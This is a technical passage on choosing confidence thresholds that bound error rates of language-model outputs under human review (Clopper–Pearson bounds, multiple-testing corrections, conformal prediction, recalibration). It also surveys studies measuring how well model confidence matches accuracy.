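Many organisations would find it easier to name the highest error rate they can accept than to put a price on every error and review. They can then choose the threshold from a sample of marked outputs, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. A sample's error rate can be low by luck, so methods for choosing the threshold add a safety margin. With a margin set for 95% confidence, at most 5% of the samples an organisation might draw would lead it to a threshold that exceeds the acceptable error rate. This holds only if future outputs resemble the marked ones.

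### Bounding the error rate at one cut-off

The organisation first collects held-out outputs, which nobody used to build or adjust the confidence score, and people mark each one right or wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 held-out outputs score at least 0.95, and 3 of those 300 are wrong. The observed selective risk at a cut-off of 0.95 is then 1%, but the real rate could easily be 2%.

The usual way to allow for this is the Clopper–Pearson upper confidence bound. For k errors among n accepted outputs, it is the error rate b that solves

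Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summing from j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from n. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the real error rate is b, and δ is the risk the organisation accepts that its bound is too low. With no errors in 300 accepted answers and δ = 0.05, only one term remains:

(1 − b)^300 = 0.05, so b = 0.0099

If there are no errors in a sample of 300 accepted answers, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. With three errors in 300, the bound is 2.6%. When there are no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of answers checked, so a 5% limit requires checking at least 59 accepted answers and a 0.1% limit requires nearly 3,000.

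Some methods give a weaker guarantee than this. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls the error rate on average over many possible samples, and warns against presenting this average as a guarantee for each sample. An average of 5% could mean that half of the samples lead to an error rate of 3% and the other half to 7%.

### Correcting for several cut-offs

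The right cut-off isn't known in advance, so several are usually tested, and each extra test is another chance for a cut-off to pass by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass among K cut-offs, each tested at level δ, as 1 − (1 − δ)^K, which is 64% for K = 20 and δ = 0.05. This assumes that the tests are independent and that none of the cut-offs meets the target. Neighbouring cut-offs share most of their accepted answers, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

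The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of cut-offs. *I-CALM* (2026) applies it to models' stated confidence, with 101 cut-offs fixed in advance from 0 to 1.00. With this correction, 300 accepted answers without an error give a bound of 2.5% instead of 1%, and a 1% bound requires 758. Geifman and El-Yaniv test fewer cut-offs with a binary search, which moves to a looser cut-off after a pass and a stricter one after a failure. With 1,000 marked outputs the search takes ten steps, so they divide δ by ten, and the bound for 300 error-free answers is 1.8%.

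*Learn then Test* (2021) describes fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing δ. The organisation chooses an order for the cut-offs before it looks at the marks, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. It can accept a bad cut-off only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Here is an invented sample of 1,000 marked outputs, with a target of 5% and five cut-offs fixed in advance:

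| Cut-off | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound with δ = 0.05 | Bound with δ = 0.01 (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.90 | 450 | 9 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 29 | 4.1% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.75 | 780 | 45 | 5.8% | 7.3% | 8.0% |

Someone who looked only at the observed error rate would choose a threshold of 0.80 and accept 70% of outputs. With the Bonferroni correction, they would choose 0.90 and accept 45%. Fixed-sequence testing starts at the highest threshold and works down. Here 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 pass and 0.80 fails, so they would choose 0.85 and accept 60%.

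Any order is valid, but a bad one can make the method useless. If the first cut-off accepts only 20 answers, its bound is 14% even if all 20 are right, so the test would stop there. Another option is to pick a cut-off using half of the marked outputs and test only that one on the other half. This needs no correction but leaves fewer answers for the test.

### Error rates and coverage in experiments

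Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on image classifiers, with a strict δ of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered everything. With a 1% target and about 5,000 marked images, the error rate on new images was 0.92% at 79% coverage. With a 5% target, it was 4.86% at 96% coverage.

Two recent methods apply the same steps to language models. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound and requires every stricter cut-off to pass as well, which amounts to fixed-sequence testing. Taken literally, its formula would fail at once, because a cut-off that accepts only one answer has an error bound of 95% even if that answer is right. A program therefore has to start at a cut-off that accepts enough answers to make a low bound possible.

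With a target error rate of 15% and a threshold set on half the data, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got 14.2% of its accepted answers wrong on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and 12.6% on TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer. Using only a tenth of the data to set the threshold lowered the error rates to about 13% and 10%, because a smaller sample requires a wider margin and so a stricter threshold.

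Wang and colleagues measure success by the share of right answers that the system accepts, which they call power. At the 15% target on CommonsenseQA it was 85%, compared with 49% for an earlier method called conformal alignment. They also tried a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality,

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

which gives 7.1% for 300 error-free answers. Surprisingly, this looser bound often had higher power on CommonsenseQA. For Vicuna-13B with a 25% target, it was 92%, against 79% for Clopper–Pearson.

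A looser bound can't lead to a more generous threshold, so the difference must come from the scoring. A trial counts as zero power if its error rate on the test half exceeds the target, and on these figures at least 13% of the Clopper–Pearson trials must have exceeded it. That doesn't necessarily violate the guarantee, which is about the true error rate, because the rate measured on the test half also varies by chance. With a threshold right at the bound, the measured rate would exceed the target about 12% of the time.

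*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) introduces the second method, CIC. The paper tests it with seven open models on the same two datasets, using 100 random splits of the data. The score was semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers vary in meaning. With a 10% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, average error rates among accepted answers were between 7.1% and 9.2%. Reported coverage ranged from 13% for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA to nearly 100% for Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA.

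However, their proof doesn't cover these results. It requires a fixed list of K cut-offs and divides δ by K, while the experiments try every score in the sample at the full δ. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which must stop at the first failure, but their program continues testing after one. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also scans many cut-offs without a correction, and therefore claims no finite-sample guarantee.

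Two of CIC's average error rates exceeded the 5% target. Vicuna-13B averaged 5.5% on CommonsenseQA, where only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and Vicuna-7B had 5.7% on TriviaQA, where only one did. A split with no threshold counts as a success under the guarantee, so one bad threshold in 100 splits is consistent with it. The result from the 14 splits is harder to explain this way, though chance in the test data or the missing correction may have contributed.

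If a model can't truly meet the target at any threshold, a sound method may still wrongly approve one in up to 5% of samples. An organisation that finds a threshold can check it by repeating the search on many random splits of its marked outputs. If the search rarely succeeds, the threshold deserves little trust.

The bound also depends on how the outputs were marked. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou count an answer as right if a program rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or more, so the bound limits the share of answers that fail this test. It does not cover any factually wrong answers that pass.

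### What a poorly ranked score costs

None of these bounds requires a calibrated score. As with a fixed review budget, a recalibration map that keeps the answers in the same order does not change which answers go to review.

How well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones determines how many outputs the system can accept. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong and the target is 5%. If the score is unrelated to whether an answer is right, the real error rate among accepted answers is 10% at every cut-off. The system can then meet the target only by sending every answer to a reviewer, which reduces coverage to zero.

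Four of the models in the CIC experiments had similar error rates on TriviaQA, which makes the effect of ranking visible. These are the results with a 5% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound:

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Error rate among accepted answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 3.9% | 67% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 3.7% | 57% |
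| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 3.7% | 39% |

Qwen2.5-7B makes only slightly more errors than Llama 3.1 but leaves more than twice as many answers for review. Most of that difference in review probably comes from how well semantic entropy separates each model's right answers from its wrong ones. The choice of bound also matters, since with Hoeffding's bound six of the seven models had no valid threshold in any of the 100 splits.

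### Conformal prediction returns a set of answers

Conformal prediction also uses held-out examples to give a guarantee, but it returns a set of answers. Suppose we have 99 marked multiple-choice questions and want the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. For each question, we note the probability the model gave to the right answer, then sort these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 0.15, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the new question's options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first three.

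Researchers call the 90% "coverage", which here means the chance that the set contains the right answer, not the share of outputs accepted without review. Coverage does not limit the error rate among answers that are alone in their set. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer, and a system accepts the answers from the 400 sets that have only one. If all 100 misses are among those 400, a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong.

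The error rate among the inputs a model answers can exceed the limit set for its conformal sets. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on language-model decisions under changing conditions, conformal sets with a 10% limit led to error rates of 24.5% and 12.1% among the answered inputs for the two models tested. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats different kinds of error guarantee as answers to different questions and doesn't rank them from weak to strong.

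*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling, because free text has no list of options. The program draws responses from the model one at a time, discards any that are too similar to one already in the set or have too low a probability, and stops when a score for the whole set is high enough. Held-out data determine the thresholds for similarity, probability and the set's score, with the kind of correction for multiple tests described above. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the held-out data, the set contains an acceptable response for at least a share 1 − ε of new inputs.

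If every draw had the same independent chance p of being acceptable, the number of draws needed to get at least one acceptable draw with probability 1 − ε would be ln(ε) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For ε = 0.1, that is 5 draws when p is 0.4, but 45 when p is 0.05. Quach and colleagues allow at most 20 draws, so a weak model cannot meet some targets.

They tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA. The share of sets without an acceptable response, averaged over 100 trials, never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, deciding when to stop from the model's probabilities instead of the number of draws cut the average set size by more than half.

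A radiologist who gets such a set has to work out which report is acceptable, so the method is more useful for offering choices than for deciding which outputs can skip review. Quach and colleagues also have a version that selects individual sentences from the responses and limits how often the selection contains any wrong sentence. This version is closer to a review threshold.

### When new inputs differ from the marked ones

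All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose 80% of the accepted answers are about billing and have a 2% error rate, while the other 20% are about contracts and have a 12% error rate. The overall error rate is 4%, which meets a 5% target. If answers about contracts grow to half of the accepted answers, the overall rate rises to 7%, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed.

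*SHIFT-JEV* tests thresholds in nine changed settings, three times each, with a 10% limit on the error rate among accepted answers and δ = 0.1. The average error rate was 6.4% for one model and 4.8% for the other, but the first model exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests and the second in 3 of 27. A valid method should exceed it in at most 2.7 of 27 tests on average. If the tests were independent, five or more would exceed it by chance about 13% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the changes broke the guarantee. The results do show that some settings can exceed the limit even when the average error rate is well below it.

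A change that makes questions harder may let few extra errors through if the scores fall too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a threshold set on easy questions rejected every hard one, so no errors got through. The paper cautions that this result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold used. A change is riskier when it lowers accuracy but scores stay high.

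The held-out sample can't reveal such a change, so someone has to keep checking a random sample of accepted outputs for errors. Because the threshold is already fixed, each check tests only one cut-off. If a random sample of 300 recent accepted answers contains no errors, the error rate over that period was at most about 1%, again with 95% confidence.

### Separate thresholds for each subject

Even when the inputs don't change, a guarantee on the average error rate can fail in one area. In the billing and contracts example, a lawyer who asks only about contracts gets a 12% error rate from a system whose average error rate is correctly guaranteed to be at most 5%.

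The direct solution is a separate threshold for each subject, but it takes many more marked outputs. For a 5% limit, every subject needs at least 59 accepted answers without an error, or 93 with one error. Twenty subjects would need 1,180 error-free answers. If the organisation wants 95% confidence that all twenty limits hold at once, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 117 error-free answers per subject, or 2,340 in total.

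Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, try to predict the right threshold for a subject without marked answers from it. They found that the open model LLaMA-65B had a lower ECE on MMLU as a whole, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, than on most of its subjects separately. Overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others.

Their recalibrator is a second, smaller language model. It reads 20 unlabeled questions from a "slice", such as a single subject or a mixture of several, and predicts a precision curve. Precision is the share of answers above a given confidence that are correct, or one minus the selective risk. The recalibrator predicts precision at ten confidence levels and interpolates linearly between them. The threshold for 90% precision is the confidence at which the curve reaches 0.90.

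To train the recalibrator, Li and colleagues made 20,000 slices by mixing subjects in random proportions, for example 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology. They had the right answers, so they could compute the true curve for each slice. They penalized overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates, because overestimates let errors through. This raised the share of test slices that reached 90% precision from 68% to 85%.

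They tested it on 2,000 new mixtures of the same subjects, using Google's PaLM2-Large. These are the results for a target of 90% precision:

| Source of the threshold | Slices that reached the target | Share of right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One curve for all training questions | 64% | 88% |
| Average of the curves for each subject | 78% | 84% |
| Curve from 20 marked questions in the slice | 47% | 86% |
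| Few-shot recalibration | 85% | 80% |

Twenty marked questions do worse than twenty unmarked ones because they are far too few to measure precision directly. The recalibrator uses the unmarked questions only to identify the subject, then relies on what it learned in training about how the model performs on that subject.

The curve can also correct the confidence scores. With few-shot recalibration, PaLM2-Large's average ECE on the slices was 0.053, 16% lower than the 0.063 with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling did no better than leaving the scores alone, since it applied one temperature to every slice, but it had a lower ECE than few-shot recalibration in 38% of the slices. The improvement was larger for LLaMA-65B, from 0.099 to 0.074.

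The recalibrator also works to some extent on subjects missing from its training data. Li and colleagues held out ten combinations of genre and language from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The recalibrator reached 90% precision in 74% of slices of this held-out data, compared with 63% for a single curve. All the experiments use questions with a fixed list of answers, so they don't show whether it would work for longer text.

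Few-shot recalibration doesn't guarantee that its threshold will meet the target, and it missed on 15% of the MMLU slices. But its predicted threshold can serve as the single cut-off to test on marked outputs from the slice. In that test, 29 accepted answers with no errors, or 46 with one error, are enough for 95% confidence that precision is at least 90%.

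## Measurements of how well confidence matches accuracy

A system with a bound on its error rate can use any confidence score, but it accepts more outputs if the score is good. Researchers mostly find that existing models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Adding examples to the prompt usually raises accuracy but does not reliably lower expected calibration error (ECE). The little evidence on answer-bias correction suggests that it does not reliably lower ECE either.

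### Where a confidence score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the probability of the answer token. For a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a program reads the probabilities of the letters and rescales them to sum to one, as with label words. This takes no extra model runs, but the provider has to release token probabilities.

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. Both are calculated from a single wording, so they can be low for a true answer that the model could have phrased in many ways.

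*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to score a model's confidence in its own answer. The model first answers a question. It is then shown the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score, called P(True), is the probability of "A". This method requires token probabilities and one extra run of the model.

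A model can also state its confidence in its reply, as a percentage or in words such as "almost certainly". Alternatively, a program can measure agreement by asking the question several times with some randomness and counting how many of the answers match the one it will use. Both methods need only the text of the replies, so they work with any provider. With ten samples, agreement is a rough measure. If the model's real rate of giving an answer is 70%, the standard error of the measured share is about 14 percentage points.

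Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. A method by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) uses a language model to check whether two answers imply each other and, if so, puts them in the same group. In its simplest form, the score is

H = −Σ p_m × ln(p_m)

where p_m is the share of samples with meaning m. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Then

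H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if they had ten different ones. A split of 7 and 3 gives 0.61, and a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.94, although agreement with the leading answer is 0.7 in every case.

Semantic entropy describes the question rather than a single answer. If the system output "Melbourne", the entropy would still be 0.80, but the agreement score for that output would be only 0.1. Entropy is also not a probability, so its AUROC can be computed directly, but its ECE can't be computed until someone fits a map from entropy to accuracy. Neither score can reveal an error that the model makes every time, because ten answers of "Sydney" have an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0.

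| Confidence score | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One more model run |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None, or one more run |
| Agreement | Text only | Several more runs |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Several more runs, plus comparisons of meaning |

Access to token probabilities varies between commercial models. Michael and colleagues could compare them with stated confidence for only three of the eleven models in their study. For GPT-4o, OpenAI released the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers counted any missing answer option as zero. They got no token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 and no usable ones from DeepSeek. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal got them from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash for *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context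 Classification* (2026). These models date from 2024 and 2025, and providers may set different access rules for newer ones, so anyone planning a system around token probabilities would need to check the exact model first.

### Lettered options and P(True) in 2022

Jiang, Araki and colleagues studied the calibration of question answering in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2021). Kadavath and colleagues cite it among earlier studies that typically found a model's probabilities needed adjusting before they were well calibrated. Kadavath's team got more favourable results when they tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on several large collections of multiple-choice questions.

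The largest models were well calibrated without adjustment, as long as the prompt labeled the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. This held even for hard sets such as LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Calibration was better in larger models, and better with five worked examples than with none. Kadavath and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's accuracy and its calibration across the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests.

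Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing that option, and even 20 examples in the prompt did not help. This bias directly caused the poor calibration, so removing it could in principle have improved both calibration and accuracy.

With no examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, but the examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was correct helped considerably on short answers and less on computer code and worked mathematics. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones. A stronger model's errors are probably more plausible, which would make them harder for the model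 itself to catch.

These results are for models trained only to predict text. Models further trained on human preferences were much less well calibrated, as described in the next section.

### Stated confidence in eleven models

Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. Each model had to give a probability for its answer or for every option, and on all but one question set it also had to write out some reasoning first. The researchers dropped replies they could not parse, as well as 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered, which left 86 of the 230 questions from a law-school admission test (LSAT).

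They report an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The size of this gap depends on how much each question set counts. Averaging their published figures over the eleven models, with equal weight for each of the six sets, gives 80% and 73%. The differences between sets are much larger:

| Question set | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic questions | 84% | 59% | +25 |
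| HaluEval (rating a given answer, about half of them false) | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT reading questions | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The averages also hide differences between models. On the LSAT questions, four models got at least 95% right and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%, for an ECE of 0.50. OpenAI's o3 was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 82%, for an ECE of 0.15. Someone who used a review threshold of 80% for both models would accept many wrong answers from GPT-4o and send many right ones from o3 to a reviewer.

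Reasoning models were not always better calibrated. On HaluEval, where a model estimates the probability that an answer attributed to it is correct, o3 had an ECE of 0.02, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.45. Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, though barely half of the answers were correct.

For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with answer-token probability. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, which usually had a slightly lower ECE. The comparison somewhat disadvantages token probabilities because the models wrote their reasoning first, which can push the answer token's probability close to 1 even when the answer is wrong.

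Abbasli and colleagues got a different result for GPT-4o on TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer. When the model reasoned first, its verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.310, compared with 0.027 for a score from token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B the reverse held, at 0.164 for verbal confidence and 0.413 for token probabilities. The two studies used different questions and asked for confidence in different ways, so neither kind of score is clearly better calibrated in general.

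All eleven models in Michael and colleagues' study are older than today's leading models. *ConfidenceBench* reports Brier scores for frontier models, but those scores are not directly comparable with these ECEs.

### Difficulty and confidence in LifeEval

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell whether difficulty causes overconfidence, because a harder test usually also differs in subject and format. Michael and colleagues therefore created LifeEval, which varies the difficulty and little else. The model is given a person's sex and the age they have already reached, then predicts their age at death and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

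The correct probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a predicted age k and a margin of r years, it is

P = Σ S_i × q_i, summing over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, given their sex and current age, and q_i is the chance that someone of the same sex aged i dies before their next birthday. Suppose a model predicts that a 25-year-old man will die at 78 and is 35% confident that this is within 5 years of the actual age. If his chance of dying between 73 and 83 is 30% according to the tables, the model is overconfident by 5 percentage points on this question. Most benchmarks can't measure overconfidence on a single question because they show only whether the answer was right.

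As the margin widened from one year to 20 years, average confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%. It should have risen much more, because the actual probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and they see it in people too. It can arise without any general tendency to be overconfident. A model that always stated 75% would look badly overconfident on a test where it got half the answers right and underconfident on one where it got 95% right. Any confidence score that varies too little with difficulty will show a milder version of this pattern. An organisation whose tasks are harder than the benchmark should therefore expect more overconfidence than the benchmark results show.

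Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for chat models. They also rounded less often, stating a multiple of 5% in 61% of replies, while chat models did so in 91%. Michael and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiong, Hu and colleagues on the same tendency to avoid precise numbers. Rounding gives many answers the same stated confidence, so a review queue needs another way to order them.

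Some models may have memorized the life tables. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, the researchers found strong signs of specific table values in 22% of all replies, and in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overconfidence on hard questions remained when they analyzed only replies with no sign of the tables. But that subset included only 35 replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45 from DeepSeek-R1, so the advantage of reasoning models on LifeEval is less certain than the overall effect of difficulty.

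### Confidence in single claims

A long answer can mix true and false statements, and one score for the whole answer does not show a reviewer which sentence to check. If four claims have confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.25, their average of 0.75 hides the claim that most needs checking.

Abbasli and colleagues score each claim separately. A language model splits the answer into statements of at most 15 words. Each claim then gets the score

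confidence = α × (share of sampled answers that contain the claim) + (1 − α) × (verification score)

The verification score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities for open models, and the model's own verbal confidence for commercial ones. If a claim appears in eight of ten samples, has a verification score of 0.6, and α is 0.5, its confidence is 0.7. The researchers choose α for each model on held-out questions where they can. They tested the method on TriviaQA and compared it with a token-probability score for the whole answer:

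| Model | ECE, whole answer | ECE, claims | AUROC, whole answer | AUROC, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.532 | 0.549 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.621 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.126 | 0.547 | 0.621 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.765 | 0.623 |

Abbasli and colleagues' figures show that ECE rose for Llama and Mistral, although they write that their method lowered it for every model. For GPT-4o, ECE fell to almost zero, but AUROC also fell and the Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.208. GPT-4o's claim scores matched accuracy better on average but were worse at separating correct from incorrect.

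GPT-4o's ECE with claim scores was 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The researchers attribute this to the model confidently repeating falsehoods, but their other figures conflict with that explanation. The error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, was only 0.002, even though the score ranked answers worse than chance. This is possible only if almost every answer was marked correct, in which case the high ECE must come from confidence that was too low. The marking may be the real problem, since GPT-4o seems unlikely to have made almost no errors on questions designed to mislead it.

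Claim-level scores still seem a sensible format for reviewing long answers, because a reviewer can use them to find specific sentences to check. These results do not show that the scores are reliable enough to decide which sentences to skip. TriviaQA is also a poor test of claim-level scoring because its answers are short, and the method should matter most for answers with many claims.

### Whether more examples lower ECE

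Few-shot examples usually make a model more accurate, and one might expect them to make its confidence more accurate too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, tested this with Meta's LLaMA models, using up to eight examples and repeating each experiment ten times. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in brackets:

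| Dataset | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.261 (37%) | 0.043 (83%) | 0.049 (82%) | 0.047 (86%) |
| SST-2 | 0.083 (61%) | 0.163 (93%) | 0.112 (96%) | 0.080 (96%) |
| RTE | 0.023 (67%) | 0.051 (74%) | 0.048 (75%) | 0.058 (75%) |
| CB | 0.069 (50%) | 0.312 (70%) | 0.192 (81%) | 0.181 (80%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.048 (36%) | 0.232 (59%) | 0.283 (64%) | 0.289 (65%) |

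A single example raised accuracy on all eight datasets in the study but also raised ECE on six. Adding more examples then lowered ECE on some datasets, but ECE was still higher with eight examples than with none on four of the seven datasets with results.

A rise in ECE can come from overconfidence or underconfidence, which affect a reviewer differently. With one example, the model was right on 93% of SST-2 reviews and had an ECE of 0.163. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the error rate, which is 0.07. At least 0.09 must therefore come from underconfidence. The model had become much better at the task without a matching rise in confidence. Underconfidence like this would send right answers to a reviewer unnecessarily.

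On CommonsenseQA the model was overconfident. Nearly all of its answers had a confidence above 0.8, although about a third were wrong. The model wrote an explanation before answering, which probably raised the answer token's probability. With no examples, the ECE was low (0.048), but this was not much use because the model was right only 36% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the number of examples or their variety matters. With eight different film reviews in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 95% accuracy on SST-2 with an ECE of 0.064. Repeating one review and its label eight times gave 82% accuracy and an ECE of 0.111. Repeating the review but giving its label only once gave 61% accuracy and an ECE of 0.219. So a longer prompt does not by itself improve calibration.

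Zhang and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Kadavath and colleagues, whose model became better calibrated when given examples. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Kadavath and colleagues used a larger model and listed the options with letters. They also tested only a few different numbers of examples, so they could have missed a rise in ECE after the first example. Zhang and colleagues suggest that model size matters, because models below 30 billion parameters can be weak without examples.

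Later results are closer to Zhang and colleagues' view. Dhar and colleagues tested newer models on eight tasks, including medical questions, toxic comments and choosing software tools. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, accuracy typically rose with more examples, but ECE improved only slightly on average. On one task, deciding when to call a tool, ECE worsened while accuracy was stable.

The choice of examples had a larger effect. Phi-4-mini's average ECE was 18.3% when the prompt contained examples similar to the input, and 25.7% when the examples were random. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the averages on four of the tasks were 10.2% with similar examples and 12.2% with random ones. But on a set of Amazon reviews, similar examples raised the ECE of Google's Gemma 4 from 14.2% to 18.9%.

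### Whether correcting answer bias lowers ECE

Papers on answer-bias correction mostly report accuracy, so there are few direct measurements of how the corrections affect confidence. Tan and colleagues, for instance, compare six corrections by accuracy alone.

The simpler corrections should do little to reduce overconfidence, because they add the same amount to the log-odds of "Positive" for every input, whereas overconfidence usually means that the log-odds are too far from zero in both directions. Suppose a model is 95% confident in all its answers, half "Positive" and half "Negative", and is right 80% of the time in each group. The "N/A" correction from earlier lowers confidence in the "Positive" answers to 0.92 and raises it in the "Negative" ones to 0.97. Average confidence is still about 0.95, so nearly all the overconfidence remains. Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds instead,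 and could bring confidence in both groups to 0.80.

A shift can still lower ECE when answer bias makes the confidence wrong. If a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.70 for a group of reviews of which only half are positive, moving 0.70 to 0.50 also corrects the confidence. The effect on ECE therefore depends on how much of the error comes from bias and how much from general overconfidence.

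Dhar and colleagues tested In-Context Calibration, which removes each example from the prompt in turn, has the model predict its label, and estimates the bias from those predictions. On Phi-4-mini with random examples, the correction raised average ECE from 25.7% to 27.8%. ECE worsened on six of the eight tasks and improved on the two where it had been highest. One of these was a set of harmful and harmless prompts, where ECE fell from 46.5% to 43.0%.

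This result shows that a correction designed for accuracy can make confidence worse, but it covers only one method on one model and comes from a team that was proposing a competing approach. The team did not run the method on the other models because it was expensive and had shown no gains in small trials. The result may not apply to contextual or batch calibration, which estimate the bias from dummy or unlabelled inputs.

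*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) improves accuracy and calibration in separate steps. On the open models GPT-J and Llama 2, the researchers first raised accuracy with a correction whose parameters they fitted to labelled data. They then rescaled the confidence scores to lower ECE without changing the answers. The combination had the best accuracy and the best ECE in most cases. Both steps used the same labelled examples, so the second needed no extra labelling.

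The examples in the prompt can also correct confidence more directly. As in surprise calibration, a program can read the probabilities the model gave each example's label before reaching it. Comparing these probabilities with the labels gives a small set of graded answers without extra labelling. Dhar and colleagues fitted a temperature to these answers, which cut Phi-4-mini's ECE from 25.7% to 9.1%. Their own method feeds the same information to a small network trained in advance on three other models and ten other tasks. It lowered ECE to 7.2% on Phi-4-mini and from 12.2% to 4.5% on Gemini-2.5-Flash. More examples improved both methods but hardly improved the calibration of the model's raw confidence.

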